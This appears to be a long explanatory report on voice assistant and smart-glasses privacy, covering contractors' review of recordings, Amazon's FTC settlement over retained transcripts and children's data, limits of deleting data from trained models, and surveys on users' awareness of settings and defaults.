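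A Google reviewer who heard a woman in distress had no clear guidelines to follow. Google gave specific instructions only for account numbers and passwords. The Guardian's source said that Apple's contractors could report an accidental recording as a technical fault but had no way to report what was in it, and that managers encouraged them to work as fast as possible. Nobody told Facebook's contractors where the audio came from or why the company wanted transcripts. Frier reported that some of them considered the work unethical because Facebook had not told users that outsiders might listen.

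Companies have good reasons not to let reviewers act on what they hear. Reviewers cannot tell a fight in a film from a real one in a few seconds of sound, and a company that called the police would be using its speakers to monitor its users. But a company that has people listen to accidental recordings can expect them to hear emergencies, and should decide beforehand how reviewers should respond.

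Reviewers took a risk by speaking out. Google's first response to VRT NWS included investigating the person who had leaked the clips, according to ITPro's *Google defends eavesdropping on smart speaker recordings*. In May 2020 Thomas Le Bonniec, who had reviewed Siri recordings for an Apple subcontractor in Ireland, gave up his anonymity in a letter to European data protection regulators. He wrote that he had listened to hundreds of recordings a day, including many made when users had not meant to activate Siri, and he complained that regulators had not acted against Apple. His letter is one person's testimony, and it does not independently confirm the earlier reports because he had helped to expose the programme in 2019. But it gave regulators a named witness they could question.

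### How the makers responded

On 2 August 2019, about a week after The Guardian's article, Apple suspended Siri grading worldwide (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). On 28 August it apologised for not "fully living up to our high ideals" and said it would stop saving Siri recordings by default (Reisinger, 2019). From that autumn, Apple would keep recordings for review only from users who opted in. Its own employees would listen to them, and it would delete recordings that Siri had made by accident (Consumer Reports, 2019).

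Google first defended the reviews as crucial to developing its technology, then suspended them. In September 2019 it said it would resume them only with recordings from users who had confirmed that they agreed to the setting. Facebook, citing the scrutiny of other companies, had paused its reviews more than a week before Bloomberg's article.

Amazon kept its reviewers and said it would let users opt out of human review. Until then, users could stop Amazon from using their recordings to develop new features, but Amazon said people might still analyse those recordings during regular review. Microsoft confirmed that employees and vendors might listen to Skype and Cortana audio, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft contractors reportedly listen to Skype phone sex calls* (2019). Microsoft later moved the review work to more secure sites.

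These responses differed most for users who never heard the news. Apple would no longer save their recordings for review, while Amazon could go on reviewing theirs. Apple had the most trust to rebuild, since it had promoted itself as the private alternative and, unlike Amazon and Google, had given users no way to refuse review except by turning Siri off. It also had less to lose from the change than an advertising company would, but the change was no less useful to people who used Siri.

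Apple and Google suspended their reviews within weeks of the first articles about them, apparently because of the publicity, since their engineering needs had not changed. Apple's move to opt-in review suggests that it had never needed everyone's recordings, although the change's effect on Siri's accuracy is unknown.

When a registered user opted in, reviewers could also hear in that user's recordings guests and children who had not agreed to anything. None of these settings prevented this.

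### Chats with Meta AI

Human review continued, and the material grew more personal as people began to confide in chatbots. In August 2025 Business Insider interviewed four contract workers who had assessed conversations with Meta AI, the assistant that Facebook's parent company builds into its apps. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, reports that users wrote to the assistant as if it were a friend or romantic partner, and sent selfies and explicit photos. The workers said that unredacted personal data turned up more often in Meta's projects than in similar ones for other Silicon Valley clients.

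Some of the personal data contractors saw came from users, who typed in their own names and phone numbers. Meta had also placed personal details beside some of the chats, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*. Meta replied that it limits what contractors see and tells them how to handle personal information. It added that contractors may see certain personal information in projects to personalise its AI, in line with its published policies.

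Personalisation makes identifying data harder to avoid. A reviewer can correct a misheard city name without knowing anything about the speaker, but has to learn about the speaker to judge whether a reply suits them. A maker could test such replies on invented profiles or volunteers, but the conversations would be less realistic. The more an assistant adapts to its user, the more personal information its maker can claim reviewers need.

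### Footage from Meta's glasses

Meta's smart glasses, sold under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands, contain a camera, microphones and Meta AI. In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* reported that workers in Kenya were labelling footage from the glasses. Sama, an outsourcing company, employed the workers, whose labels helped Meta's AI interpret what the camera captures. The workers said the footage showed people undressing, having sex and using the toilet, as well as bank details. One said of the people filming: "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording."

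The footage came from users who had opted in to sharing data for AI training, according to Fortune (2026). Business Standard (2026) pointed out that Meta's terms also say it may review people's interactions with its AI. Alexa and Siri users had less notice in 2019, when the makers did not mention human reviewers. But people who agree to help train an AI may not realize that a stranger may watch their footage. Similarly, Facebook's users in 2019 had asked for transcripts of their voice chats, not for a person to listen to them.

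Opting in also means less when users don't know that they are recording. UploadVR explains that after an update, a question such as "Hey Meta, what kind of plant is this?" was enough to make the glasses take a picture. This made the assistant more useful, but also made a misheard "Hey Meta" much more likely to capture an image nobody wanted. In the United States and Canada, a feature called Live AI could capture video too. A false activation on a kitchen speaker records a few seconds of talk, but on glasses it can record whatever the wearer is looking at, and contractors may then see it.

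In April 2025 Meta removed the option that let owners of its glasses turn off the storage of voice recordings. Owners who use the voice assistant can still delete recordings of their requests, but only after Meta has stored them. Apple had moved in the opposite direction in 2019, when it responded to criticism by ceasing to save Siri recordings by default.

Less than two months after the Swedish report, Meta ended its contract with Sama, which on 16 April gave redundancy notices to 1,108 employees. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. The timing does not prove that Meta was punishing the workers for talking, and a maker could reasonably drop a contractor that failed to protect intimate footage. Whatever Meta's reason, workers at other contractors have now seen redundancies follow after Sama workers described their work to a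 newspaper.

Lawsuits followed in the United States. In March 2026, plaintiffs sued Meta in California, alleging that it advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending recordings to contractors who could view and label them. *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs added bystanders to the case on 31 August. They argue that even a person who notices the glasses and agrees to be filmed has not agreed to let reviewers overseas inspect the recording. Meta disputes the allegations and says it will fight them. *Meta faces lawsuit over Ray-Ban glasses and privacy concerns* (The News International, 2026) reports that more than 70 people also sued in September, claiming that workers had seen intimate images of them.

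In October 2026 an owner of three pairs of Ray-Ban Meta glasses wrote on Reddit that all three had recorded ordinary conversations without the wake phrase "Hey Meta". The recordings and transcripts appeared in the owner's Meta AI app even though the setting that lets the assistant respond without the phrase was off. Several other owners described similar activations. Keverenge (2026) cautioned in *Big surprise* that nobody at Android Authority had reproduced the fault and that there was no evidence it was widespread. Meta said that the issue "has been resolved" without explaining what had gone wrong.

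Six days later a Californian who had worn his Meta glasses daily sued the company. *Meta AI Glasses Lawsuit* (Levine, 2026) summarises the complaint in *Subia v. Meta*. The man alleges that the glasses recorded him talking to family, friends, doctors and financial institutions even though he had not activated the glasses. He does not claim to know the cause, but the complaint cites owners' reports that the recording light began coming on unexpectedly after a software update. It also quotes Meta's help page, which says that "trained reviewers" may process stored voice interactions to improve Meta's products. The allegations are unproven, and Meta had not responded in court by late November.

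If the allegations are true, the mistake could affect many people, since more than 7 million pairs of the camera-equipped glasses were sold in the past year, according to the complaint. The plaintiff says he found the conversations in his account's Voice Activity Log. A wearer can open that log and delete the conversations, but the doctor or relative they were talking to cannot.

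## How long were recordings kept, and did deletion work?

Until mid-2019, when Alexa users deleted recordings, Amazon erased the audio but kept written transcripts in some of its systems, so deletion didn't fully protect the people recorded. Amazon kept recordings that users didn't delete indefinitely.

The most detailed account comes from *United States v. Amazon*, a lawsuit that the Justice Department brought on 31 May 2023 for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Amazon had signed a settlement a week earlier, so no court weighed the evidence for the allegations in the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), although Amazon had already confirmed some of them.

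### One deletion request

Suppose that in early 2019 a mother found a recording in the Alexa app of her daughter asking for a joke, and deleted it. She had read on Amazon's settings page that she could delete voice recordings at any time. The play control and the text of the request disappeared from the screen. Most people would have taken this to mean that Amazon had deleted both the recording and the text.

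The government said Amazon deleted the audio but, without telling users or parents, left transcripts in "residual data stores", where it could still use them to improve its products. In a summary of the case for businesses, the FTC explained that a child's leftover transcript also kept an identifier linking it to the child's account.

Amazon had admitted part of this four years before the lawsuit. In May 2019 the technology site CNET reported that Amazon kept transcripts after the recordings were deleted, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon admits Alexa voice recordings are kept indefinitely*. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware then wrote to the company. Roll Call's *Why does Alexa save transcripts of user conversations?* (2019) quotes an Amazon spokesman's statement that deletion removed transcripts from "our main Alexa systems and many subsystems" and that Amazon was working on the rest.

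In its reply to Coons on 28 June, Amazon (2019) again described an "ongoing effort" to clear transcripts from its other storage systems. Coons had also asked whether there were any transcripts a user could not delete. Amazon referred him to the same answer without saying yes or no.

Amazon therefore confirmed that copies of transcripts remained after deletion. It also told Coons that it trained Alexa on transcripts, but did not say whether these included the leftover copies. The government's complaint is the only evidence on that question and for the claim that the practice ended in mid-2019.

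The leftover copies may have begun as an oversight. A large service often stores the same sentence in several places, such as the user's history page, the logs engineers use to trace faults, and training data. A delete button deletes copies only from the systems that programmers have connected to it. But an oversight doesn't explain why Amazon kept promising deletion once it knew about the copies. A note beside the button could have warned users that a text copy might remain.

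Users could not have discovered the problem themselves, because a failed deletion looks exactly like a successful one. With a false activation, an Echo's light at least gives them a chance to notice.

### Four years of location faults

Amazon had a longer-lasting problem with location data. The Alexa app asks for the phone's location so that Alexa can give a local forecast or suggest nearby restaurants, and Amazon told users that they could delete this data whenever they liked. The government alleged that Amazon also held copies in secondary storage that deletion requests did not reach, and that employees regularly used those copies to improve Alexa. It gave these dates:

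| Date | What happened, according to the government |
|---|---|
| February 2018 | Amazon discovered the problem |
| October 2018 | Amazon wrongly treated it as corrected |
| April 2019 | Amazon discovered that the problem remained |
| September 2019 | Amazon took corrective action, but found more deletion errors |
| August and September 2020 | Amazon found further errors |
| February 2021 | Amazon found further errors |
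| Early 2022 | Amazon found further errors |

Amazon found these faults through its own repeated checks, which suggests it cared about deletion. But it made its first real correction 19 months after first discovering a fault, and during that time its employees could still use data that users had asked it to erase. The government said Amazon had still not told the affected users by May 2023.

Failed deletion matters more when many people can access the remaining recordings. The government alleged that from August 2018 to September 2019, 30,000 Amazon employees had access to Alexa users' voice recordings, and that about 15,000 of them had no business need for it. Many didn't work on Alexa products. Amazon's own "least permission" policy prohibited such unneeded access.

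The complaint gives no figure for how many of the employees with access ever played a recording. Bloomberg Law's *Thirty Thousand Amazon Workers Could Access Alexa Data, FTC Says* (2023) noted that it was unclear how many still had access.

### Keeping everything by default

From the first Echo onwards, Amazon kept recordings and transcripts indefinitely by default. It confirmed in its letter to Coons that it kept both until the customer chose to delete them.

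These recordings add up. Amazon's figures in *Garner v. Amazon* imply that an average device makes about 240 recordings a month. At that rate, a household that bought an Echo in mid-2015 and left the settings alone would have had about 23,000 stored recordings by the time of the 2023 settlement:

240 recordings × 12 months × 8 years = 23,040

About 230 of the recordings would have come from false activations. Amazon told Coons that processing audio not meant for Alexa "provides no value to Amazon", but it kept such recordings the same way as the others.

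In September 2019 Amazon began letting users have their recordings deleted automatically after 3 or 18 months. The same household would then have had about 720 or 4,320 recordings stored at any time, depending on the setting. The government pointed out that Amazon introduced this option two months after the FTC first demanded information from the company, and that Amazon kept indefinite storage as the default.

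### Why keep children's speech?

The default applied to children too. In May 2018 Amazon launched a children's version of its Echo Dot speaker, along with services that let parents control what their children could do with Alexa. More than 800,000 children under 13 eventually had their own Alexa profiles, which contained their name, birth date and gender and were linked to a parent's profile.

American law is stricter about children's data. Under the rule that implements the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a company may keep personal information it collects online from a child under 13 only as long as reasonably necessary for the original purpose. Parents can also have the information deleted. The government alleged that Amazon broke both requirements and still held information about thousands of children who no longer used their profiles.

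According to the complaint, Amazon said it kept children's recordings indefinitely to respond to their commands, let parents review the recordings and improve Alexa's speech recognition.

The first reason is weak. As the government replied, Amazon needs a recording for only a few seconds to answer a request. Amazon may need to keep some of what a child says for longer, such as a reminder, but it can store the reminder without the recording.

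The second reason is stronger. A parent might want to know what a child has been asking, or might treasure a recording of a four-year-old's voice. Tessa Gorman, the acting US attorney in Seattle, accepted that some parents would be delighted to have such recordings, but said in the Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty* that keeping them "needs to be the parent's choice". An option to save recordings would have served these parents, and few parents can have been supervising their children through a profile that nobody had used for years.

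Improving speech recognition was the best of the three reasons. Children's speech differs from adults', so a recogniser trained mostly on adults will misunderstand children more often. Better training data helps both the children who use Alexa and Amazon, for which the children's recordings were, in the government's words, "a valuable data bank".

The government answered briefly, asserting that Amazon did not need to keep recordings forever to go on improving Alexa, but not explaining how long would be enough. Old recordings are still of some use to engineers, who can play the same set to each new version of a recogniser to see whether it makes fewer mistakes. But they can do this with a selected sample from families who have agreed to it, and don't need every request from 800,000 children.

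Apple keeps most Siri transcripts for no more than two years, though it may keep the ones it has reviewed, a small share, for longer. This suggests that a maker can improve an assistant without keeping everything.

Because Amazon settled, no court decided how long a company may keep children's speech for training. Samuel Levine, then the FTC's director of consumer protection, gave the regulator's view that COPPA doesn't let companies keep children's data forever for any reason, "and certainly not to train their algorithms".

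On the day of the settlement, Amazon said publicly that it disagreed with the FTC's claims and denied breaking the law. It said that it had discussed its approach to COPPA with the FTC before launching the children's service, that it required parents' consent, and that parents could delete recordings or choose not to have them saved. Amazon said it kept the recordings to show parents how their children used Alexa and to provide and improve its services.

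Parents had these controls by 2023, but when a parent used the delete button before mid-2019, Amazon did not fully carry out the deletion.

### What the order changed

Judge Tana Lin approved the settlement on 19 July 2023. Its terms are in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief*. "Stipulated" means that both sides agreed to the order. Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations in it, except for the facts that gave the court jurisdiction.

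Amazon had to pay a civil penalty of $25 million, or about $31 for each child profile. The money went to the US Treasury, not to families. According to the complaint, Amazon's annual revenue was more than $380 billion, which is about $25 million every 35 minutes.

The order's main privacy requirements may have cost Amazon more because of the engineering involved. When a user asks Amazon to delete recordings or location data, it must delete all of them, including full transcripts. When a parent asks, it must delete all the personal information Alexa has collected from the child. Amazon may not mislead users about what it keeps, who can access it or how deletion works. For ten years, a vice-president must certify compliance annually, and Amazon must keep records of deletion requests and how it handled them. These records matter because outsiders cannot see whether a deletion has worked.

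Amazon also had six months to create a process for finding child profiles that nobody had used for at least 18 months. Once it finds one, it has 90 days to delete the child's personal information, unless a parent asks to keep it or the child starts using the profile again.

The order also covers "any comparable successor or replacement service", so Amazon could not escape it by renaming Alexa, and it clearly applies to Alexa+. Its protection for adults is limited, though, because it defines voice information as only audio and full transcripts of that audio. The duty to delete an adult's voice information therefore doesn't cover typed requests or the emails and documents that people now give Alexa+.

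The order addressed several of the government's complaints only weakly. The government had criticised indefinite retention, but the order still let Amazon keep adults' recordings by default until the users deleted them. It also set no time limit on keeping the recordings of children who were still using their profiles, though COPPA's general limit continued to apply.

The order also requires Amazon to run a privacy programme for 20 years, with yearly risk assessments, limits on employees' access and training for the staff who carry out deletions. But the programme covers only location data from the Alexa app, not voice recordings, even though the allegation about 30,000 employees concerned access to recordings. The two sides may have agreed to this limit because the location faults had recurred most often, but they did not explain it publicly.

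Users learned little from the settlement itself. It required Amazon to post a notice for six months in its Alexa FAQs and on its dashboard for parents. The notice described the new policy on inactive child profiles but did not mention that Amazon had kept transcripts and location data after users tried to delete their data.

### What a trained model keeps

The order bars Amazon from using a deleted recording to create or improve any "data product", a term that includes models. But Amazon may keep using models it built before the deletion.

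A very simple program could learn how long people pause in the middle of a request by averaging 1,000 recordings and storing the result, 0.40 seconds. If Amazon then deleted one of the recordings, the program would still contain the 0.40 figure, which that recording helped produce.

With an average, an engineer could remove that recording's influence by arithmetic. If the pause in it lasted 1.40 seconds, the average of the other 999 would be:

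(1,000 × 0.40 − 1.40) ÷ 999 = 0.399 seconds

The engineer would need the 1.40 figure to do this, so someone would have to either make the correction before the deletion or keep the figure.

A speech recogniser stores millions of numbers, called parameters, which together determine how it turns sound into text. During training, it transcribes a recording, and the training software compares the result with the correct transcript. The software then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error:

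new parameter = old parameter − step size × slope of the error

The slope is how quickly the error rises as that parameter increases. The software repeats this for huge numbers of recordings, usually in small batches. Afterwards the model contains the adjusted parameters but no audio files to delete.

An engineer also cannot simply reverse one recording's adjustment. The software calculated every later adjustment from parameters that the recording had already changed, so those adjustments would have been slightly different without it.

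The sure way to remove a deleted recording's influence on a model is to train the model again without it. This is expensive, and a maker that gets deletion requests every day could not retrain a large model for each one. Engineers can reduce the retraining by dividing the training data into groups and training a separate small model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. But they have to plan this in advance, and the combined system may be less accurate. Other methods adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from the recording, but it is harder to prove that they have worked.

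An easier solution is to leave deleted recordings out the next time the maker trains a model from scratch. The order effectively requires this. What happens is less clear if Amazon instead trains an old model further on new data, as developers often do. The new data would not include the deleted recordings, but the old parameters may still reflect them, and the order expressly lets Amazon keep using earlier models.

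The exception for earlier data products covers more than speech recognisers, because the order's definition also includes "derived data" and anything a company infers from recordings. If Amazon had inferred from an adult's Alexa requests that the household liked Thai food, the wording suggests that it could keep the inference after deleting the requests. Such an inference can affect the user more directly than a tiny change in a recogniser's parameters.

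Training a speech recogniser on someone's recordings probably does that person no lasting harm. One request among millions changes the recogniser very little, and it transcribes speech rather than replaying old recordings. Training a large language model on transcripts carries more risk, because the model can sometimes reproduce unusual passages from its training text, and a transcript may contain a name or an address.

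The maker benefits from all the recordings together. If every parent deleted every recording tomorrow, Alexa would interpret children's speech as well as it does today. Deletion can prevent someone from opening a family's recordings later, but it doesn't remove what those recordings contributed to the product.

The FTC has gone further in other cases. Its 2022 settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, required the company to destroy algorithms it had built with data improperly collected from children. Destroying Alexa's speech models would have affected far more people, including many who depend on the assistant, so there was a case for a milder remedy here. But the milder remedy let Amazon keep the improvements it had already made with transcripts that users thought they had deleted.

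### How long makers keep data in 2026

Amazon and Apple now publish more detail about retention. The table combines Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* and longer FAQ with Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* (February 2026) and *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* (October 2026). The table's entry on the option to keep everything on Alexa comes from TechRadar's *Every Alexa privacy setting and how to change them*.

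| Assistant and setting | Recordings | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa, save everything | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them |
| Alexa, automatic deletion | 3 or 18 months after the last request in a chat | The same |
| Alexa, don't save recordings | Deleted after Amazon processes the request | 30 days after the last request in a chat |
| Alexa in the Amazon Shopping app | Deleted automatically | Until the user deletes them |
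| Siri, default | Not stored | Up to two years, or longer if reviewed |
| Siri, user has opted in to help improve it | Up to two years, or longer if reviewed | The same |

Amazon doesn't state Alexa's default retention setting on its privacy page. According to the government, the default in 2023 was still to save everything. Amazon continues to describe automatic deletion as something users can choose.

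In half of these rows, the maker keeps the transcript longer than the audio. Text takes up much less space than sound, is easier to search, and can train language models directly, so a maker loses less by giving up recordings than it may appear to. Amazon still keeps the text but, unlike in early 2019, now discloses this.

After the settlement, Amazon said that customers could choose not to have recordings or transcripts saved. By 2026 the setting covered only recordings, and Amazon kept transcripts for 30 days to let users review them and to improve its services. Either the policy had changed or the earlier statement had overstated what the setting did. Even with the setting on, the audio still goes to Amazon, and the company has withdrawn an option that let some Echo devices process requests locally.

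When a user deletes an Alexa conversation, Amazon still keeps records of Alexa's actions and the user's product searches, and it may keep copies of data that it has separated from the user's account. If the user reported a problem with an answer, Amazon also keeps a copy of the related transcript. Amazon gives no deadline for completing a deletion, and Alexa may keep using the data to personalise its answers until the deletion is complete.

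Some of these records are necessary, since someone who deletes the recording of an alarm request still wants the alarm to ring. But Amazon may also keep information from Alexa+ that isn't needed in this way. If a user deletes a document they shared, Amazon may keep text extracted from it, descriptions of its pictures and a summary, to improve its services and personalise the user's experience. If the document is a letter from a hospital, the extracted text may contain everything the user wanted to keep private. This resembles the 2019 problem with transcripts, but Amazon now explains the practice in an FAQ.

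Amazon's *Children's Privacy Disclosure*, updated in April 2026, gives no fixed period for keeping children's information. Amazon says it keeps this information as long as it needs it for purposes that include improving its products. The company still trains models on children's recordings and transcripts. It removes profiles after 18 months without use unless a parent opts out.

Google has replaced Google Assistant with Gemini on many devices. Its 2025 terms for Gemini set automatic deletion at 18 months by default, which users could change to 3 months, 36 months or never. This default protects people who never open the settings, which Alexa's default in 2023 did not. But if human reviewers had seen a conversation, Google kept it for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even if the user deleted the original.

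Apple's approach makes stored speech harder to trace but also harder to delete. It labels Siri transcripts with a random identifier that changes several times an hour and isn't linked to the user's Apple account. In 2019, Apple used one identifier for each device and separated the data from it after six months (Apple, 2019), so the current system makes it harder to assemble one person's requests into a history. A transcript can still identify someone who says a name or an address.

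The delete button for Siri history removes the transcripts stored on the user's device. Apple describes no way for users to delete the copies on its servers, and it would have trouble finding a particular user's copies because they have no lasting identifier. Amazon can find a user's transcripts because it links them to an account, but anyone with access can also use that link to identify the speaker.

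A maker can avoid this trade-off by not storing the request. In June 2026, Apple (2026) announced a rebuilt Siri that handles some requests on Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, and said these servers do not store users' personal data or make it available to Apple.

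## Did users know, and did the settings give them a choice?

Many owners didn't know that the makers kept their recordings, so the settings for deleting them were no help. Most owners also left the settings unchanged, so the makers' defaults usually determined what happened to their speech.

### What owners understood

Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues surveyed 116 American owners of Amazon and Google speakers in February 2019 (*Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, 2019). At the time, both companies kept recordings until the user deleted them, but only 48% of the owners knew this. Another 41% thought the companies kept recordings temporarily, and the rest either weren't sure or thought the companies kept nothing.

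Both companies also had a web page where users could replay and delete their recordings. Of the 116 owners, 51 knew that the page existed, 28 knew that they could delete recordings there, and 9 had ever done so. Those 9 were 8% of all owners, but about a third of those who knew about deletion. The other 19 who knew said they had nothing they needed to delete, so some of the low use was by choice.

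The researchers also asked owners what they thought once they knew. A browser extension fetched five randomly chosen recordings from each owner's account, so they were judging their own requests. Owners considered permanent storage unacceptable for 47% of the recordings. They objected to review by an employee for 31% and to review by a computer program for 15%.

The survey comes close to measuring what users would accept if they were plainly informed, and respondents often rejected permanent storage. It may understate the objections, because people who worry about surveillance are less likely to buy a smart speaker or install a researcher's browser extension.

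People who know about a control don't always use it. For *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (2018), Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub interviewed 17 American users at home in 2017, after each had kept a diary about their speaker for a week. Fifteen knew that they could look through their recordings, but only one had deleted any. Eleven knew about the button that switches off the microphones. Two of them used it, one to stop a child from playing with the speaker, and neither was sure that it worked. Several users wanted something like a web browser's private mode, which would stop the speaker from saving a request.

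The confusion continued after the 2019 publicity about human review. *Alexa, How Do You Protect My Privacy?* (Hernández Acosta and Reinhardt, 2024) reports an August 2022 survey of 1,103 German owners, with quotas to match the population's age, gender and education. Only 14% said that makers stored recordings indefinitely, which the researchers counted as the correct answer. Some of the others may also have been right, since not everyone owned an Echo and some owners may have turned on automatic deletion. But only 40% agreed that employees could view their data, three years after journalists had reported that they did.

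### Finding the switch

In autumn 2025, De Clark, Bobkova and Shrestha set up a Google Home Mini, an Echo Dot and Siri on a MacBook in Canada, using new accounts. They reported in *Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices* (2026) that Amazon still kept recordings and transcripts indefinitely unless the user deleted them or turned on automatic deletion.

Three young adults then tried to switch off voice history on each device. They took an average of 95 seconds with Google, 103 with Alexa and 140 with Siri, whose switch is outside the Siri menu. Three people are too few for a reliable comparison, but their times suggest that people can find these switches when told to look for them.

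Siri's awkward menu does less harm than it would on an Echo. Apple stores recordings only from users who opt in, so it keeps none from a customer who never finds the switch. On Alexa, participants learned that switching off voice history could take up to 36 hours to have any effect, which made them less confident that it would work.

Whether users protect their privacy may depend more on their confidence with the settings than on how much they worry. Campbell and Shrestha (2026), in *Privacy by Voice*, surveyed 469 Canadians aged 16 to 24. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents scored 3.61 on concern about privacy but only 2.52 on trust in the companies that make the assistants and understanding of what those companies did with data. The best predictor of whether respondents took precautions, such as deleting their history, was how confident they felt about managing the settings. But they answered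 only once, so the survey can't show whether confidence leads people to change settings or changing settings makes them more confident.

### The setting that Amazon withdrew

Until March 2025, some Echo owners could stop Amazon from receiving their recordings by turning on "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", a setting that made the device process the audio itself. According to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*, it worked on the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, and only in the United States with the device set to English. Amazon said less than 0.03% of customers used it.

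On 14 March Amazon emailed those customers that it would end the setting on 28 March, because the generative AI features it was adding to Alexa relied on its servers. It moved the customers to "Don't save recordings", which still sends the audio to Amazon.

With the replacement, users lose some features. Alexa's Voice ID recognises who is speaking, so people who ask about their calendar hear their own appointments. Reid (2025) explains in *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent* that Voice ID uses saved recordings and would stop working from 28 March for anyone who chose not to save them. Personalised music, shopping and reminders would stop too, according to Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon*. Some of this loss may be avoidable, since software can in principle recognise a voice from a stored profile without a recording of every request.

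Amazon also withdrew "Do Not Send" from people who had no interest in Alexa+. It explained why the new features need its servers, but the three Echo models had been processing the audio of ordinary requests themselves. In an article from Washington University in St. Louis, the researcher Umar Iqbal said there were other ways to add language models that would leave users more control over their data. Amazon would have had to keep supporting a separate way of handling speech for very few people, so its case for ending the setting depends largely on how little customers used it.

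### Does low use mean that nobody minded?

Hardly anyone turned on the strong privacy setting Amazon offered, which could suggest that hardly anyone minded sending their recordings. Some people don't mind. In the German survey, 20% of owners gave not caring about privacy settings as a reason for not changing them. A Canadian focus group participant in *Convenience vs. Control* (2026) said, "I generally don't really care how they're using my data".

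But most Alexa customers could not have used "Do Not Send" even if they had wanted to. Besides limiting it to three models, Amazon never offered it outside the United States, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. It isn't clear whether the 0.03% refers to all Alexa customers or only to those with a suitable device. If it refers to all of them, the rate among people who had the option was higher:

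rate among those with the option = 0.03% ÷ share of customers with the option

If 3% of customers had the option, only 1% of those customers used it. For 10% of them to have used it, only 0.3% of all customers could have had the option, which seems too small a share for three models that included an Echo Dot. The setting was probably unpopular, though its limited availability makes it look less popular than it was.

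Ignorance may explain more. Nobody appears to have measured how many owners of the three models knew about "Do Not Send". In the German survey, however, 32% of owners said they did not use privacy settings because they did not know the settings existed. This was the most common reason, ahead of complexity (9%) and lack of time (7%).

The German owners also liked the idea of processing recordings only on the device, which Amazon had never offered them. But they could agree with a survey statement without giving anything up, and Reid points out that on-device processing is still less accurate than processing on a maker's servers. Some people who liked the idea might have switched on-device processing off after the speaker misheard them a few times.

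Amazon could reasonably stop paying for a feature that so few customers used, but low use is weak evidence that the other 99.97% had agreed to send their recordings.

### What the default decides

Users who don't know about a setting, never get round to changing it or have no strong view are left with the default. Suppose that 5% of users opt out when a maker saves recordings by default, and that 5% opt in when it doesn't. In each case 95% keep the default, but the same people can't be both happy to share their recordings and unwilling to, so neither figure shows what most of them want.

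Comparitech's *A complete guide to smart speaker privacy* reports that Amazon saves recordings by default and Google doesn't. In 2019, Apple and Google made human review of recordings opt-in, while Amazon made it opt-out. TechCrunch objected that Amazon's users had to understand the risk and act on it, and that Amazon mentioned its reviewers only deep in the settings.

None of the three companies appears to have published the share of users who opted in or out of human review. Apple's and Google's opt-in rates would be especially useful because they would show what share of users agreed when asked. Without these figures, the best evidence comes from surveys.

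Malkin and colleagues asked owners how long a company should store their data. About 26% wanted it to keep the data until they deleted it themselves, and another 10% would let the company decide. Nearly two thirds wanted the company to delete it after a fixed period, with a median of 28 days. Permanent storage, the default at the time, therefore suited only about a third of the owners.

In the same survey, 78% said they would probably turn on automatic deletion if they could. Amazon and Google introduced it later in 2019, but users had to turn it on themselves. The shortest time they could set before recordings were deleted was three months, longer than nearly half the owners wanted. People often say they will change a setting and then don't, which is a good reason for makers to choose a default that most people would accept.

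### The exchange that users accept

The makers' best argument is that users get a good deal: a cheap speaker and an assistant that improves with their recordings. Many users knowingly accept this. For 74% of the recordings in Malkin and colleagues' survey, owners found it acceptable for the company to use them to improve the assistant. Only 28% of owners had ever had privacy concerns about their speaker.

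Eleven of the 17 users Lau and colleagues interviewed said they had traded some privacy for convenience or were willing to. One, who was content with this, said, "I think the battle of privacy and convenience has been won by convenience." Three thought the companies needed voice data to improve the speakers. Respecting users' choices means accepting that these answers were sincere.

For some of the others, though, acceptance was closer to resignation. Two users had once taken great care to protect their privacy but gave up because avoiding the big companies' services took too much time. Six had either never thought about the exchange or tried not to. Lau and colleagues also interviewed these users in 2017, when users had not been told clearly that people might listen to their recordings.

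Surveys of voice assistant users leave out people who decided against using one. *Feature Creep or Just Plain Creepy?* cites a survey of 1,160 people in which users of voice assistants were less worried about privacy than non-users and trusted Amazon and Google more. Lau and colleagues also interviewed 17 people who had considered buying a smart speaker and decided against it, eight of them because of privacy. Not buying one was probably the most effective privacy choice available. Customers who already owned an Echo when Amazon withdrew "Do Not Send" no longer had that choice, although they could still unplug the device.

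Most users accepted giving up recordings for a better assistant. The owners in Malkin and colleagues' survey were much less willing to let a maker keep every recording forever, which isn't necessary to improve the assistant.

### Guests and other bystanders

Bystanders don't even have the choice of not buying the device. In Malkin and colleagues' survey of owners, 37% of the recordings were mainly of someone other than the respondent, usually another member of the household. Respondents also judged that more than a tenth of all the recordings were accidental, although the researchers had already removed those that Amazon or Google had recognised as mistakes. That is far above the 1% in *Garner v. Amazon*, possibly because Amazon's figure leaves out mistakes the company didn't notice.

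People who live with the registered user often cannot change the settings, and one choice may have to serve the whole household. *Who's Listening?*, which combined a survey of 90 people with an expert evaluation of two assistants, found that the controls offered little flexibility for individual preferences. The registered user may also be the person a bystander least wants to have the recordings. One man told Lau and colleagues that he checked what house sitters had asked his speaker because he found it entertaining.

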